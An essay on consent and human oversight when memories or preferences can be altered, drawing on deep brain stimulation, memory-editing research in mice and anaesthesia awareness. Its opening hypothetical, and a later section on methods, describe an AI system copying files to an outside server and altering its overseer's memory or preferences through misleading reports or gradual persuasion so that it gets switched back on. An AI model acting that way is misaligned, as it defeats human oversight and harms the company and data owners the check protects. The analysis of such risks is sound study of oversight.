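# Consent and human oversight when an AI can alter memories or preferences

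## What consent and oversight require of a person's mind

Informed consent is permission from someone who is able to decide, understands what matters about the choice, and has not been coerced or manipulated. Medicine and research ordinarily use it to decide whether one person may do something substantial to another. Human oversight of an AI system means that people watch the system, judge what it does, and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Both depend heavily on what a person remembers and cares about, so a system that can change those things threatens both. No current system can edit a chosen human memory, but parts of the problem already exist in hospitals, laboratories and ordinary conversations with chatbots.

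Suppose a company runs an AI system overnight and pays a reviewer to watch it. An alarm sounds because the system has begun copying files to a server outside the company. The reviewer reads the log, decides that the system shouldn't be doing this, and stops it. By morning she no longer remembers the alarm. The day manager finds the system idle and asks her whether he can switch it back on, and she can't think of a reason to say no.

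The reviewer is an *overseer*, a person whose task is to watch an AI system, judge what it does and correct or stop it. She has undergone a *memory alteration*, which is any change to what a person remembers, whether a memory is removed, added, weakened or distorted. The same decision could also result from a *preference change*, a change in what a person wants or values, whatever its cause. In that case, she remembers the alarm in every detail but has stopped minding overnight whether the system copies files, so she tells the manager to go ahead.

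### The conditions of consent

Could the reviewer have agreed to lose that memory? In *Informed Consent*, the bioethicists Beauchamp and Faden (1995) divide consent into seven elements. Competence and voluntariness are preconditions. The person is then told the material facts, receives a recommendation, and understands both. Finally, the person decides in favour of the plan and authorises it.

Most of these are easy to apply to the reviewer. Material facts are the ones a reasonable person needs in order to choose among the alternatives, and they clearly include the fact that there is an alarm in the hours she is about to lose. Competence, or *decision-making capacity*, is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular choice at a particular time, so she might have it at the start of her shift and lack it at five in the morning. Voluntariness rules out threats and what Beauchamp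 and Faden describe as "influences that engineer the outcome". A system that made her want to forget before asking for her consent would have engineered the outcome.

People tend to leave authorisation out of their account of consent. Beauchamp and Faden cite a 1982 survey in which American physicians explained what "informed consent" meant to them. Only 26 percent mentioned the patient's permission or agreement, and most seemed to think that explaining the treatment was enough for consent. On the stricter view, a person must intend to authorise a proposal and know that she is doing so, rather than merely go along with it.

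In a looser sense, consent is whatever approval satisfies an institution's rules. Approval can meet either standard without meeting the other. A thoughtful minor can authorise a treatment in the strict sense and still fail the legal test. The reviewer might satisfy every company rule by ticking a box beside the words "cognitive wellness support" on her first day, without authorising anything in the strict sense.

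The list of seven leaves out the power to withdraw. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a substantial intervention on a capable adult who refuses it is normally impermissible, even if she repeatedly agreed to it earlier, and research participants may leave at any point. The entry also suggests that some of these rights may be impossible to sign away, such as the right not to enter a trial that one cannot leave.

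Memory matters most for withdrawing consent. The other conditions mainly concern the moment of choosing, and a person with a poor memory can often meet them if she can hold the facts in mind long enough. But to withdraw, she has to know later that there is something to withdraw from. If she forgets that she agreed to an ongoing series of memory edits, she still has the right to stop them, but in practice she can't use it because she doesn't know there is anything to stop.

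### Observing, judging, intervening

Oversight requires the person to remain reliable for other people's sake, which consent mostly doesn't. This requirement has three parts.

*Observing* means noticing what the system does. Some of this needs only a moment's attention, as when an alarm sounds, but much of it requires comparing what the system does now with what it did before. For example, forty copied files are alarming if the system copied none last week, but an overseer who falsely remembers it copying forty every night can see the correct figure and notice nothing odd.

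*Judging* means deciding whether the thing observed is acceptable. The overseer needs a standard, which depends partly on what she cares about, and a preference change damages that standard. Her eyesight, memory and reasoning may all be sound, yet she reaches a different verdict because the copying no longer bothers her.

*Intervening* means correcting or stopping the system, and it continues after someone presses the button. The reviewer pressed hers at ten past two. The stop then had to stay in place until somebody had found out what went wrong, and it stayed only as long as somebody knew why it was there. All three parts worked during the night, but the link between the night and the morning, which in this example was the reviewer's memory, failed.

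An overseer's values can change without undermining oversight. A reviewer who learns that a certain alarm is always caused by a faulty sensor should stop caring about it, and one who could not learn this would be bad at her job. But her standards should change because of what she learns about the system, not because the system has altered her memories or preferences.

### Three questions about one morning

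Saying that the reviewer "was manipulated, so the safeguard failed" combines at least three separate questions: whether anyone has wronged her, whether any permission she gave was valid, and whether the check she was there to provide still works. A small change to the story can change the answer to one question without changing the others.

1. The system alters her memory in secret, but the alarm also prints on a machine in another building that the system cannot reach. The day manager reads the printout and leaves the system off. Someone has wronged her, she gave no permission, and the check works.
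2. Before the handover she goes to a long-planned session of electroconvulsive therapy, a treatment for severe depression that can cost patients some of their recent memories. Her doctors told her so and she chose it freely. Nobody has wronged her and her permission is valid. There is no printout, the manager restarts the system, and the check has failed.
3. She collapses at four in the morning, and an emergency treatment that saves her life also costs her the night. She gave no permission, since she was unconscious. On the usual view of emergencies nobody has wronged her. The check has failed here too.

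The first question is harder than it looks in these cases, because the reviewer may never find out what was done to her. Consent still seems necessary even when the public could never learn of a violation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts this against the popular view that consent is required because violations destroy public trust. The violation also seems to wrong the patient herself, rather than only the people who would suffer from a later loss of trust. The entry gives the example of a surgeon who experiments on a patient while she is under anaesthesia, which is a gross violation even though he interrupts no action of hers. Much the same is true of editing a reviewer's memory while she sleeps.

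What if she would have been glad of it? The same entry imagines language models good enough to predict which refused treatments a patient would later welcome. If consent existed only to protect people's welfare, a sufficiently good prediction could replace it, and most people's sense that it could not is a reason to think that consent does some other job as well. (What that job is remains in dispute. The entry goes through autonomy, self-ownership, freedom from arbitrary control and several more, and finds trouble with each.)

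There is a serious case for leaving these choices to the individual. Racine and Affleck (2016) argue in *Changing Memories* that general worries about memory-modifying treatments should not override the decisions of patients who stand to benefit. They note that doctors have prescribed the blood-pressure drug propranolol for decades without reports of patients losing their memories or identities. They acknowledge that abuse happens, citing MKUltra, the CIA-funded programme that tried to use LSD and electroconvulsive therapy for brainwashing, but object that rules for ordinary clinics end up being based on the worst cases.

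This seems largely right for patients, including the reviewer in her role as a patient. She should have her therapy. But her permission covers only what happens to her. The check exists for the company and whoever owns the files, and she cannot consent to its failure on their behalf. The sensible response is to leave the decision about treatment to her and to keep an *independent record*, meaning evidence of what happened that passes through neither the overseer's memory nor the system she oversees, such as the printout in the other building.

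Such a record protects much less against a preference change. A reviewer who has stopped caring about copied files will read the printout, agree that it is accurate, and still restart the system.

### How a system could alter an overseer

An AI could alter the reviewer's memories or preferences by acting directly on her brain, by giving her information that changes what she remembers, or by gradually shifting what she wants over a long interaction. These methods are at very different stages of development.

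Direct alteration of memory has gone furthest in mice. Ramirez, Liu and colleagues (2013), in *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus*, used optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that an implanted optical fibre can switch them on. Their mice carried a genetic system that tagged neurons as they became active, unless a drug in the food blocked the tagging. The experimenters removed the drug while the mice explored a harmless box, so that the cells that responded to that box were tagged, and then put the drug back. The next day they gave the mice foot shocks in a different box while using light to reactivate the tagged cells. The mice later froze in fear in the first box, where they had never been shocked, but not in a third box. Mice did not show this fear if their tagged cells could not respond to light, or if they received the shocks without the light.

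Two further results matter for oversight. In a follow-up, the mice acted on the false memory, avoiding a chamber that the experimenters had linked to the shock by the same method. The true memory was also weaker, since the altered mice froze less than the controls in the box where the shocks had really happened.

The method is narrower than "implanting a memory" suggests. It worked in one part of the hippocampus, the dentate gyrus, but failed in the neighbouring CA1 region, where the groups of cells that respond to two different boxes overlap far more. In a later review, *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus*, Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu (2014) point out that they had linked an existing memory to a shock, not created a new one from nothing. They say it is unclear how this relates to false memories in humans.

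Newer tools adjust the strength of a memory. In *Cell-type- and locus-specific epigenetic editing of memory expression*, Coda, Watt and colleagues (2025) changed the regulation of a single gene, *Arc*, in the dentate gyrus cells that fear training had activated in mice. Turning the gene down made the mice freeze less, and turning it up made them freeze more. This worked even when the editing began four days after training, once the memory had settled. In a separate experiment, the team reversed the strengthening within the same animal. The method changes how strongly a mouse shows one learned fear without changing what the fear is about.

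Leuenberger (2022), in *Memory Modification and Authenticity*, found no robust and easily usable way to edit a particular human memory. Guevara and Muñoz (2026), in *Disembodied neurorights?*, still judge that neurotechnology cannot modify memory with high precision. Optogenetics requires an irreversible genetic change to the neurons and has been used in humans only in isolated clinical cases.

Propranolol is the best-studied candidate in people. In theory, recalling a memory makes it briefly unstable, and a drug that blunts stress hormones during that window lets the memory settle again with less emotional force. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol in the prevention and treatment* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled seven trials of the drug against post-traumatic stress disorder, with 251 participants in total, and found a benefit (relative risk 0.65, 95% confidence interval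 0.45 to 0.93). This result is less solid than it sounds, because the trials mix people who took the drug within hours of an accident with people who had been ill for months or years, and not all the trials used a placebo. One trial, in 66 adults with chronic symptoms, found a difference from placebo only at the three-month follow-up, not during the six weeks of treatment. Leuenberger reports that attempts to replicate the drug's effect on recalled memories failed.

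These trials measured symptoms, so a patient whose score falls may still remember the crash as well as before. If propranolol affected the night reviewer at all, she would most likely still know about the alarm but feel less troubled by it. That would threaten her ability to judge more than her ability to observe.

Information alone can alter a person's memory, without surgery or drugs. Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu describe the two usual ways memory goes wrong. In *suggestibility*, a leading question or a piece of misinformation becomes part of the memory. In *misattribution*, a person remembers something correctly but assigns it to the wrong source. Tan and Lim (2020), in *A practical approach to the ethical use of memory modulating technologies*, cite an experiment by Shaw and Porter in which suggestive interviewing produced false memories in 70 percent of participants. That figure depends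 heavily on how a study distinguishes remembering an event from coming to believe that it happened, but the effect itself is long established. Experiments with AI summaries and AI-run witness interviews show that text and images from AI systems can produce it too. So a system with no access to a reviewer's brain might still alter her memory of an incident by writing the report she reads about it.

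Long interaction is the hardest route to measure because there may be no single moment when a change occurs. A reviewer who talks to the same system every night for a year will probably want somewhat different things by the end, as she would after a year with a new colleague. Leuenberger suggests sorting such changes by the process that produced them, not by how large or central they are. If a hypnotist makes someone dislike apples, the dislike is inauthentic even if apples were never important to her identity. This test distinguishes a reviewer who spent the year learning which alarms are false from one whose objections the system wore down. It does not establish where manipulation starts between those two cases, and philosophers and lawmakers still disagree about that.

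## A patient whose brain stimulator changed his capacity to decide

Doctors already use a device that can change a patient's mood and judgement while it is on, though the changes sometimes reverse when it is switched off. In *deep brain stimulation*, a surgeon implants electrodes in the brain and connects them to a battery-driven stimulator near the collarbone. Doctors can then adjust or stop the current from outside the body. They mostly use the treatment for Parkinson's disease, a progressive illness that makes people slow, stiff and shaky, when drugs stop controlling the symptoms or cause side effects the patient can't tolerate.

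*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man who went into hospital in a manic state caused by the brain stimulator he had received for Parkinson's disease three years earlier. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and had run up serious debts. A mood stabiliser didn't help. Adjusting the stimulator restored his insight and judgement, but his Parkinson's symptoms returned so severely that he couldn't leave his bed. His doctors found no setting that prevented both the mania and the severe Parkinson's symptoms.

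That left him to choose between living in a nursing home, clear-headed but severely disabled, and living on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well. After a thorough ethical evaluation, his doctors considered him competent to decide about his treatment when he was not being stimulated. In that state he chose the stimulation and the ward, so he was legally committed to a psychiatric hospital.

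As the man's illness progressed, the margin shrank between a current too weak to help him move and one strong enough to disinhibit him, according to Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017) in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, a Dutch article on the ethics of deep brain stimulation in psychiatry. So the trade-off he faced at the end was much worse than most patients expect when they agree to surgery, and his original consent could hardly have covered it.

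### What he gave up by choosing

Nobody seems to have wronged this man, and his consent looks valid. He knew the alternatives and had lived both with the stimulator on and with it off, while most patients have not experienced the treatment they are considering. But his power to withdraw is doubtful, because he no longer had the capacity to reconsider once the current was on.

In *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, Glannon compares the choice to an advance directive, a document in which a competent person says how doctors should treat her once she can't decide for herself. A person with Alzheimer's disease loses that ability gradually and permanently, whereas the Dutch patient lost it as soon as stimulation resumed and could regain it if somebody stopped the current. He also didn't want to be manic, but accepted the mania as a side effect of the stimulation that let him move.

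Glannon argues that because the incapacity is reversible, the doctors should offer to stop the stimulation at a later date, wait for the patient's competence to return, and ask him again. They could not offer this to someone with dementia. But if the patient competently refuses these future interruptions, Glannon thinks the doctors must respect that too.

This last step is doubtful. The man has a good reason to refuse, since every interruption puts him back in bed. But he is deciding about life on a psychiatric ward before he has lived there for long, and if he gives up the interruptions, he will have no chance to say, while competent, that he regrets the decision. His position resembles that of a research participant who wants to sign away the right to leave a trial. Finding out whether he still agrees seems to justify a short period of immobility.

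### How a current can change what someone wants

The electrodes in the Dutch case were in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that is critical for movement. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, describe the circuits around it. Doctors want to influence the motor circuit, which runs from the motor areas of the cortex down through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back up. Three other circuits run alongside it, one for planning and emotional control and two associated with emotion and inhibition, so current intended for the motor circuit could spread into them.

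*Psychiatric Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease Patients* (2022) reports that, in a fairly small group of patients, psychiatric effects depended on which part of the nucleus the electrodes had reached. It advises surgeons to aim for the upper, outer part and avoid the parts connected to emotion and thought.

Stimulation does not always make patients more reckless. Glannon cites one study in which stimulated patients made impulsive decisions without considering all their options. But *Impulsivity and Compulsivity After Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson’s Disease* (Scherrer, Smith and colleagues, 2020) reports that in most studies patients had fewer impulse-control disorders after surgery than before. Some of that improvement may come from patients taking lower doses of Parkinson's drugs, because the drugs themselves can lead to gambling, overspending and hypersexuality. Comparisons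 of the same patients with the device on and off avoid this problem, but their results are mixed.

Mania damaged the Dutch patient's judgement, but stimulation may also change what a person likes while apparently leaving his judgement intact. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes one such patient, Mr. B, who had lived for 46 years with obsessive-compulsive disorder that drugs and therapy had not brought under control. In 2006 surgeons implanted electrodes aimed at his nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. Within six months, with behavioural therapy added, his score on the standard symptom scale had fallen from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild).

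Mr. B. had never cared much about music. His tastes had stayed the same for decades, and he liked the Rolling Stones best. About half a year after the operation, he happened to hear Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years. When the stimulators ran down or were accidentally switched off, he stopped listening to Cash without noticing and went back to his old favourites.

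This is a single case, and the evidence that the current caused the change comes from flat batteries and accidents, not from a blinded test. Mantione and colleagues suggest that stimulation may have altered how his brain processes musical reward. They reject the idea that he had simply swapped one obsession for another, because the listening gave him pleasure, no anxiety preceded it, and he felt no discomfort when he couldn't listen. Another possibility is that the treatment made him more confident and the songs suited him better as a result. Even his return to his old favourites would fit this explanation, if his confidence fell when the battery ran down.

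### Why ask with the device off?

The Dutch doctors followed the rule that if a device changes how a person decides, doctors should ask him about it while it is off. The rule seems right, but it raises the question of why the answer he gives with the device off should have authority.

Mr. B. is a problem for the view that the right baseline is the patient's state before anyone interfered. With the device off, he was dominated by an illness he had had since his teens. With it on, he felt calm and assertive, and called himself "Mr. B. II", a new and improved version. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (2023) notes that suppressing pathological thoughts can give such patients more mental clarity and let them act more as they want to. A change that would count as a side effect in Parkinson's disease may be part of recovery from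 obsessive compulsive disorder.

Patients disagree about which state, treated or untreated, is really their own. *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* (Pugh, 2020) discusses interviews in which some people with Parkinson's disease felt that treatment had damaged who they were, while others felt it had restored the self they had before the illness. *Losing Meaning* (2021) describes patients who insist they haven't changed at all, though their families disagree.

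The Dutch patient wasn't in a neutral condition with the device off, either. He had advanced Parkinson's disease, which commonly affects mood and motivation as well as movement. Wilt and colleagues give estimates that 30 to 40 percent of patients have depression or anxiety, and 17 to 70 percent have apathy. Parkinson's drugs also affect mood and impulse.

A better defence of the rule is that the man could understand and weigh his options with the device off but not with it on. On this view, his decision with the device off had authority only because he had the capacity to make it. If another patient were too depressed to weigh his options until stimulation lifted the depression, then by the same reasoning his doctors should ask him with the device on.

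Did his despair at being bedridden distort his choice? Glannon thinks not, or not enough to matter. Mild depression doesn't by itself remove the capacity to decide, and a desperate person can still understand what he is choosing. This seems right. Misery at being unable to move is one of the facts that the decision is about, and a competence test that disqualified people for suffering from their illness would disqualify a great many patients. (People also weigh such things very differently. Glannon mentions Freud, who refused anything stronger than aspirin for his painful cancer until near the end, because he preferred to think clearly.)

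Psychiatric illness makes the problem harder, since it may affect the abilities that a competent choice requires. Leentjens and colleagues point out in the 2017 article that fairness seems to require doctors to give priority to the patients with the most severe symptoms, but those patients may also be the least able to consent.

Assessing competence doesn't settle which decision to respect when a patient is competent both with and without stimulation but decides differently in each state. Pugh distinguishes two ways this could happen. In the first, stimulation makes a patient behave in ways he himself rejects. Pugh cites an elderly man who became aggressively hypersexual under stimulation and said, once the urges had passed, that he could not control them. Such a patient can still decide whether the treatment is worth having. In the second, stimulation changes the values the patient uses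 to make that decision, and Pugh doubts that medical ethics currently gives doctors enough guidance about which of his decisions to respect. Limited interview evidence from patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder suggests that they act differently after treatment without fundamentally changing their values, so this second, more difficult kind of conflict may be rare.

Even when the patient is competent in both states, his doctors still have a reason to ask him what he wants with the stimulator off. A device that changes what someone wants can also make him approve of the device. If he says with the current on that he would like it left on, he may well be right, but his doctors can't tell from this answer alone whether the treatment is good for him or has made him like it. His answer with the current off is useful because the current isn't producing it at that moment. This argument is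 about evidence and doesn't require a theory of which self is the true one.

A patient whose stimulator has been switched off is not in the same state as if he had never been stimulated. Glannon mentions reports of rebound depression in people treated for depression when their stimulators were turned off. If doctors ask a patient soon after switching off whether he wants stimulation, he might beg for it because stopping it has made him feel terrible.

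When neither state is neutral, it makes sense to ask the patient in both, more than once, and to compare his answers with what he said before surgery. If the answers agree, it barely matters which state has authority. If they disagree, doctors should first check whether he lacks capacity in one of the states. If he has capacity in both, there may be no fact that settles the matter, and the safest choice is usually the one he can reverse. Families can help interpret a change, but Pugh warns against letting them make the final decision, because people tend to identify someone's "true self" with whatever they themselves consider good.

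All of this depends on being able to restore the person's earlier state by turning the system off. If a system changed the night reviewer's preferences over a year of conversation, turning it off would not restore her earlier preferences so that someone could ask her again. Even with a stimulator, the rule protects the patient only if someone whose judgement the device hasn't altered is responsible for turning it off.

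### How often stimulation changes people

Cases like these have had a large influence on ethics, which Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018) argue is disproportionate in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*. They reviewed more than 1,535 articles and concluded that ethicists had come to treat personality change as an established effect of stimulation, even though few primary studies supported the many papers of ethical argument. In a reply to their critics, *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble* (2020), they add that such claims can do harm, and that researchers who spread an unsubstantiated fear bear great responsibility if it leads people to delay or refuse a useful treatment.

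The imbalance has persisted. Of the 77 works in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025), 65 were reviews, commentaries and other texts of opinion, ten were interview studies, and two contained original quantitative data. (A review of ethical perspectives will naturally turn up a lot of opinion, so this is a poor measure of how much clinical evidence exists.)

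The measurements there mostly support Gilbert and colleagues. Wilt and colleagues found very little evidence that stable traits, such as extraversion, conscientiousness or novelty-seeking, change after stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Most studies reported no change or mixed results. However, patients fairly consistently reported being better able to work, socialise and enjoy their leisure.

The studies were small, so they could have missed modest effects, and only one was a randomised trial. The questionnaires may also miss what patients care about. Pugh describes a study of 27 people with Parkinson's disease who, in interviews, reported important changes that the personality scales failed to detect. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, accept that ethicists should fit their claims to the evidence, but describe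 themselves in the subtitle as "Deflating, but not Bursting" the bubble.

The dispute about personality also leaves out much of what matters for consent. Wilt and colleagues exclude most psychiatric disorders from their definition of personality, so an illness like the Dutch patient's mania falls largely outside their findings. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (2024) lists mania and its milder form, hypomania, among the most common psychiatric disorders seen after this treatment, along with depression, psychosis, anxiety, suicidal thoughts and hypersexuality. It also says these conditions remain poorly understood. According to Wilt and colleagues, doctors can usually deal with such effects quickly by changing the settings. The Dutch case was so unusual because his doctors could not do this.

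When seeking consent, doctors should therefore tell patients that mood and judgement can change, that adjusting the stimulator usually helps, and what they will do if it doesn't. They should avoid telling patients that they are likely to become someone else. The best time to agree on when to switch the stimulator off and ask the patient again is before the operation, while the question is still hypothetical.

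### Stimulators that adjust themselves

A conventional stimulator delivers the current a clinician has programmed until someone changes the setting. An *adaptive* stimulator also records electrical activity through the implanted electrodes, and its software adjusts the current in response. In Parkinson's disease, the usual signal is the beta rhythm, activity at roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second, which tends to be stronger when a patient is slow and stiff. In one common design, the software raises the current when the rhythm's strength goes above an upper threshold, lowers it when the strength falls below a lower one, and otherwise keeps it the same.

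In February 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration approved an adaptive system made by Medtronic. The main trial behind it, ADAPT-PD, enrolled people who were already doing well on constant stimulation. According to results published later that year, most of them did about as well on the adaptive setting, measured by how many hours a day they could move well without troublesome involuntary movements. The comparison with constant stimulation was not randomised, and the patients knew which kind they were getting. The trial is decent evidence about movement in patients who were already stable, but much weaker evidence about whether letting software vary the current affects mood or judgement.

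Clinicians still choose which signal the software follows, where the thresholds lie, and the highest and lowest current it may use. The patient has less control than he would over a drug, which he can stop taking. Many patients can turn their stimulators on and off but, as Leentjens and colleagues note, they depend largely on their doctors for the settings.

A patient with an adaptive device consents to a range of currents and a rule for adjusting the current within it. He won't approve each change, and he may not notice most of them. The upper limit protects his judgement, because the beta rhythm is a guide to movement but an imperfect guide to anything else. If the Dutch patient's device had been adaptive and its limit set too high, the software could have kept raising the current to relieve his stiffness while he became manic. But a limit low enough to keep him competent might have left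 him stuck in bed.

Choosing a target would be harder with a stimulator that tracked mood. Someone would have to decide how cheerful or anxious the patient should be, and if he later said he was happy with the target, the device might be part of the reason. Before agreeing to such a device, he would need to know who would be allowed to change the target and the limits, and how often someone would turn the device off and ask him again. His doctors could check the stimulator's log to see what current it had delivered, but the log wouldn't be an independent record.

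## Sedation that prevents the memory of a procedure

Doctors deliberately alter memory every day, usually with the patient's agreement, when they sedate people for procedures such as an endoscopy, in which they pass a camera down the throat. They often use midazolam, a benzodiazepine like Valium. It makes people calm and drowsy and keeps them from forming lasting memories of most of what happens next. A patient may answer questions and turn over when the nurse tells her to, then believe an hour later that she slept through the procedure.

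Midazolam causes *anterograde amnesia*. After the injection, the patient still takes in what is happening and can hold it in mind briefly, but her brain doesn't store it. The drug doesn't erase memories she had already stored, so she will still remember the waiting room. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Practice Advisory for Intraoperative Awareness and Brain Function Monitoring* (2006) describes two trials in which researchers showed patients pictures after giving them midazolam but before the general anaesthetic. Midazolam reduced the patients' recall of the pictures. The advisory also notes that many anaesthetic drugs cause amnesia at doses well below those that suppress consciousness, so at some doses someone can have an experience and keep no memory of it.

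A doctor may tell the patient beforehand that she might feel some discomfort but probably won't remember it. If she understands this and agrees, her consent looks as good as consent to most treatments. She is still competent when she gives it, and she knows roughly which hour she will forget.

Some patients seem to agree to sedation expecting to be asleep. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' *NAP5 Report and findings of the 5th National Audit Project*, a large British audit of patients who were unexpectedly aware under anaesthesia, includes 32 reports from people who had only been sedated. Sedation isn't meant to make patients unconscious, so their awareness didn't mean that anything had gone wrong. In the audit's chapter on incidence, Cook and Pandit estimate one such report for every 15,500 sedations by anaesthetists, about the same rate as after general anaesthesia, though this estimate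 rests on only 20 reports.

The amnesia can also undermine the patient's next consent. If she has an endoscopy every year and her doctor asks how the last one went, she will say it was fine, whether she dozed through it or struggled. Advisory Board (2019) describes a patient called Johnson who woke during a procedure, heard someone yell "Hold her arms!" and felt "pure terror" before going under again. She had received midazolam, but she remembered the episode vividly and kept reliving it for days. She had woken under sedation before, but this was the first time the distress had stayed with her. Because the drug didn't block the memory, she suffered afterward, but she also learned something about these procedures that she would want to know before agreeing to another.

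### If a patient wakes during surgery

General anaesthesia is supposed to prevent the experience as well as the memory. Occasionally a patient wakes anyway, and if she has had a drug that paralyses her muscles, as many operations require, she can't move or speak. Glannon asks in *The Neuroethics of Memory* whether an anaesthetist who notices this may give her an amnesia-inducing drug without her prior consent. He also asks whether she would be harmed if she had no memory of being awake, and how she would know it had happened.

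The case for giving the drug is that remembering can do lasting damage. *The 5th National Audit Project (NAP5) on accidental awareness during general anaesthesia* (2014) reports that 75 percent of experiences of awareness lasted less than five minutes, but 51 percent of patients were distressed and 41 percent suffered longer-term harm. Glannon's own answer, quoted in InSight+ (2014), is that the anaesthetist might be justified even when consent is impossible, assuming the drug is safe and effective, because he would be protecting the patient from a harm that nobody could have foreseen. This resembles the usual justification for emergency treatment. A paralysed woman in the middle of an operation cannot give a considered decision, and she came in hoping to be unconscious and to remember nothing.

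But the patient has a claim to know what happened to her, and she may need to know. Cook and Pandit cite an analysis of 26,490 patients in which those with a history of awareness were five times as likely to experience it again. A patient who doesn't know that she woke can't warn her next anaesthetist, complain, or ask what went wrong. If the anaesthetist caused the problem by giving her too little anaesthetic, the person deciding whether she should forget is the person she would complain about. InSight+ raises a worse possibility, that the drug could wipe out the memory of an insult or a criminal assault.

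These two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because preventing a memory is different from hiding an event. The anaesthetist can give the drug, write down what happened, and make sure that somebody tells the patient the next day. The patient then knows what happened even though she can't remember it. Giving the drug seems justified on those terms but is much harder to defend without them, because the argument from distress supports sparing her the memory but not keeping her ignorant. Telling her may frighten her, and she may imagine something worse than what happened, but doctors often have to give patients frightening news.

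It would be better to ask patients before the operation whether they would want a drug to help them forget if they woke during it. *Minimizing harm via psychological intervention*, Shepherd's reply to Glannon, suggests that telling patients they might wake, and what it would be like, would respect their autonomy and might also reduce the harm. The Royal College of Anaesthetists points out that routine consent doesn't cover waking during surgery, so a patient who wakes may think she is dying. The American advisory recommended telling only patients at substantially increased risk, though it found no studies of the effects of telling patients. An anaesthetist who is already having that conversation could also ask about the drug, and would then not have to guess what the patient wants. The patient's answer would be *advance consent*, permission given before an intervention that will change the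 person who gave it.

Midazolam could do much less at that point than the dilemma assumes. If the anaesthetist notices that the patient is awake and injects the drug four minutes after she wakes, it would probably calm her and might stop her from remembering what comes next, but it would not remove what she had already stored. It isn't a painkiller either, so if she is in pain, she needs pain relief and a deeper anaesthetic, both of which her original consent covers. The American advisory describes doctors giving a benzodiazepine after such an event "in the hope that" it will "rescue" the patient from recall, but it seems uncertain whether this works. Propofol, a common anaesthetic, might stop the memory from settling if the anaesthetist gave it as soon as she woke. Erasing a memory that had already settled would require a different drug and the patient's consent to a different kind of change.

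Even the evidence for giving midazolam in advance is mixed. The advisory cites one double-blind trial in which fewer patients reported awareness after midazolam than after a placebo. But *Inhalation of volatile anesthetics via a laryngeal mask*, a study in Taiwan, found that midazolam made no significant difference to how many patients reported awareness.

### Keeping one hand free

An anaesthetist cannot rely on a racing heart, rising blood pressure or tears to show that a paralysed patient is awake. In the audit's chapter on monitoring, Pandit and Nimmo cite a study in which most episodes of wakefulness produced none of these signs.

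The *isolated forearm technique* lets the patient answer. Before injecting the paralysing drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around one arm until it blocks the blood supply. He then injects the drug elsewhere, so it can't reach the hand beyond the cuff, and asks the patient to squeeze his hand. If she does, he can give her a different command to check that the movement wasn't a coincidence, or ask her to squeeze twice if she is in pain. In one version, he deflates the cuff after twenty minutes and inflates it again before any further dose.

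*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017) reports a test of 260 adults at six sites. The researchers gave the command shortly after the anaesthetist had passed a breathing tube into the patient's windpipe (*intubation*). Twelve patients responded, and five of them signalled that they were in pain. The researchers later questioned 253 of the patients, and none remembered anything from the operation.

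In *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (2022), Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues repeated the test with 338 people aged 18 to 40, and 37 responded. Women responded about twice as often as men (13 percent versus 6 percent). Patients who received anaesthetic continuously until the tube went in had less than half the odds of responding, so giving it this way might prevent many of these episodes. According to the University of Sydney's *During general anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022), nearly half of the responders indicated pain. None of them remembered the commands afterwards, though one participant clearly recalled the surgery.

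Patients report awareness far less often than this. The NAP5 audit compared the number of reports patients had made to the health service with the number of operations. Other researchers have used the Brice interview, a short set of questions about the last thing a patient remembers before going to sleep, the first thing on waking, and anything in between.

| Method | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
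| Forearm test, adults (*Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation*) | Responses to a command after intubation | 12 in 260 (about 1 in 22) |
| Forearm test, ages 18 to 40 (Lennertz and colleagues) | Responses to a command after intubation | 37 in 338 (about 1 in 9) |
| Brice interview (Cook and Pandit) | Memories patients report when an interviewer asks | About 1 in 600 |
| NAP5 audit (Cook and Pandit) | Memories patients report without such an interview | About 1 in 19,000 |

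The ratio of the first rate to the last is not a reliable measure of forgetting. The audit covers every kind of general anaesthetic, including many without a paralysing drug, after which reports of awareness are very rare. Among operations with a paralysing drug, the audit's rate rises to about 1 in 8,200, which is still almost 400 times lower than the rate in the 2017 forearm study. The forearm studies were also small and tested patients at one unusually stimulating moment. In some earlier ones, more than a third of patients responded, partly because they had received very low doses of anaesthetic.

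Still, much of the gap probably comes from amnesia. The forearm test detects a response when it happens, whether or not the patient's brain stores the experience. An interview can find only what she still remembers, and the audit could find only what she remembered and decided to tell someone.

That last step misses many cases too. Cook and Pandit estimate that for about every forty patients the Brice interview would identify, only one makes a report. They suggest that some people find the experience too trivial to mention, while others find it too traumatic to talk about. One person who contacted the audit had waited 62 years. The wording and timing of the questions also affect how many cases are found. The Royal College cites a study that used repeated structured interviews and found awareness in 1 patient in 100. In another study, researchers asked patients a day after surgery whether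 they had had any problems with the anaesthetic, and found awareness in only 1 in 6,279.

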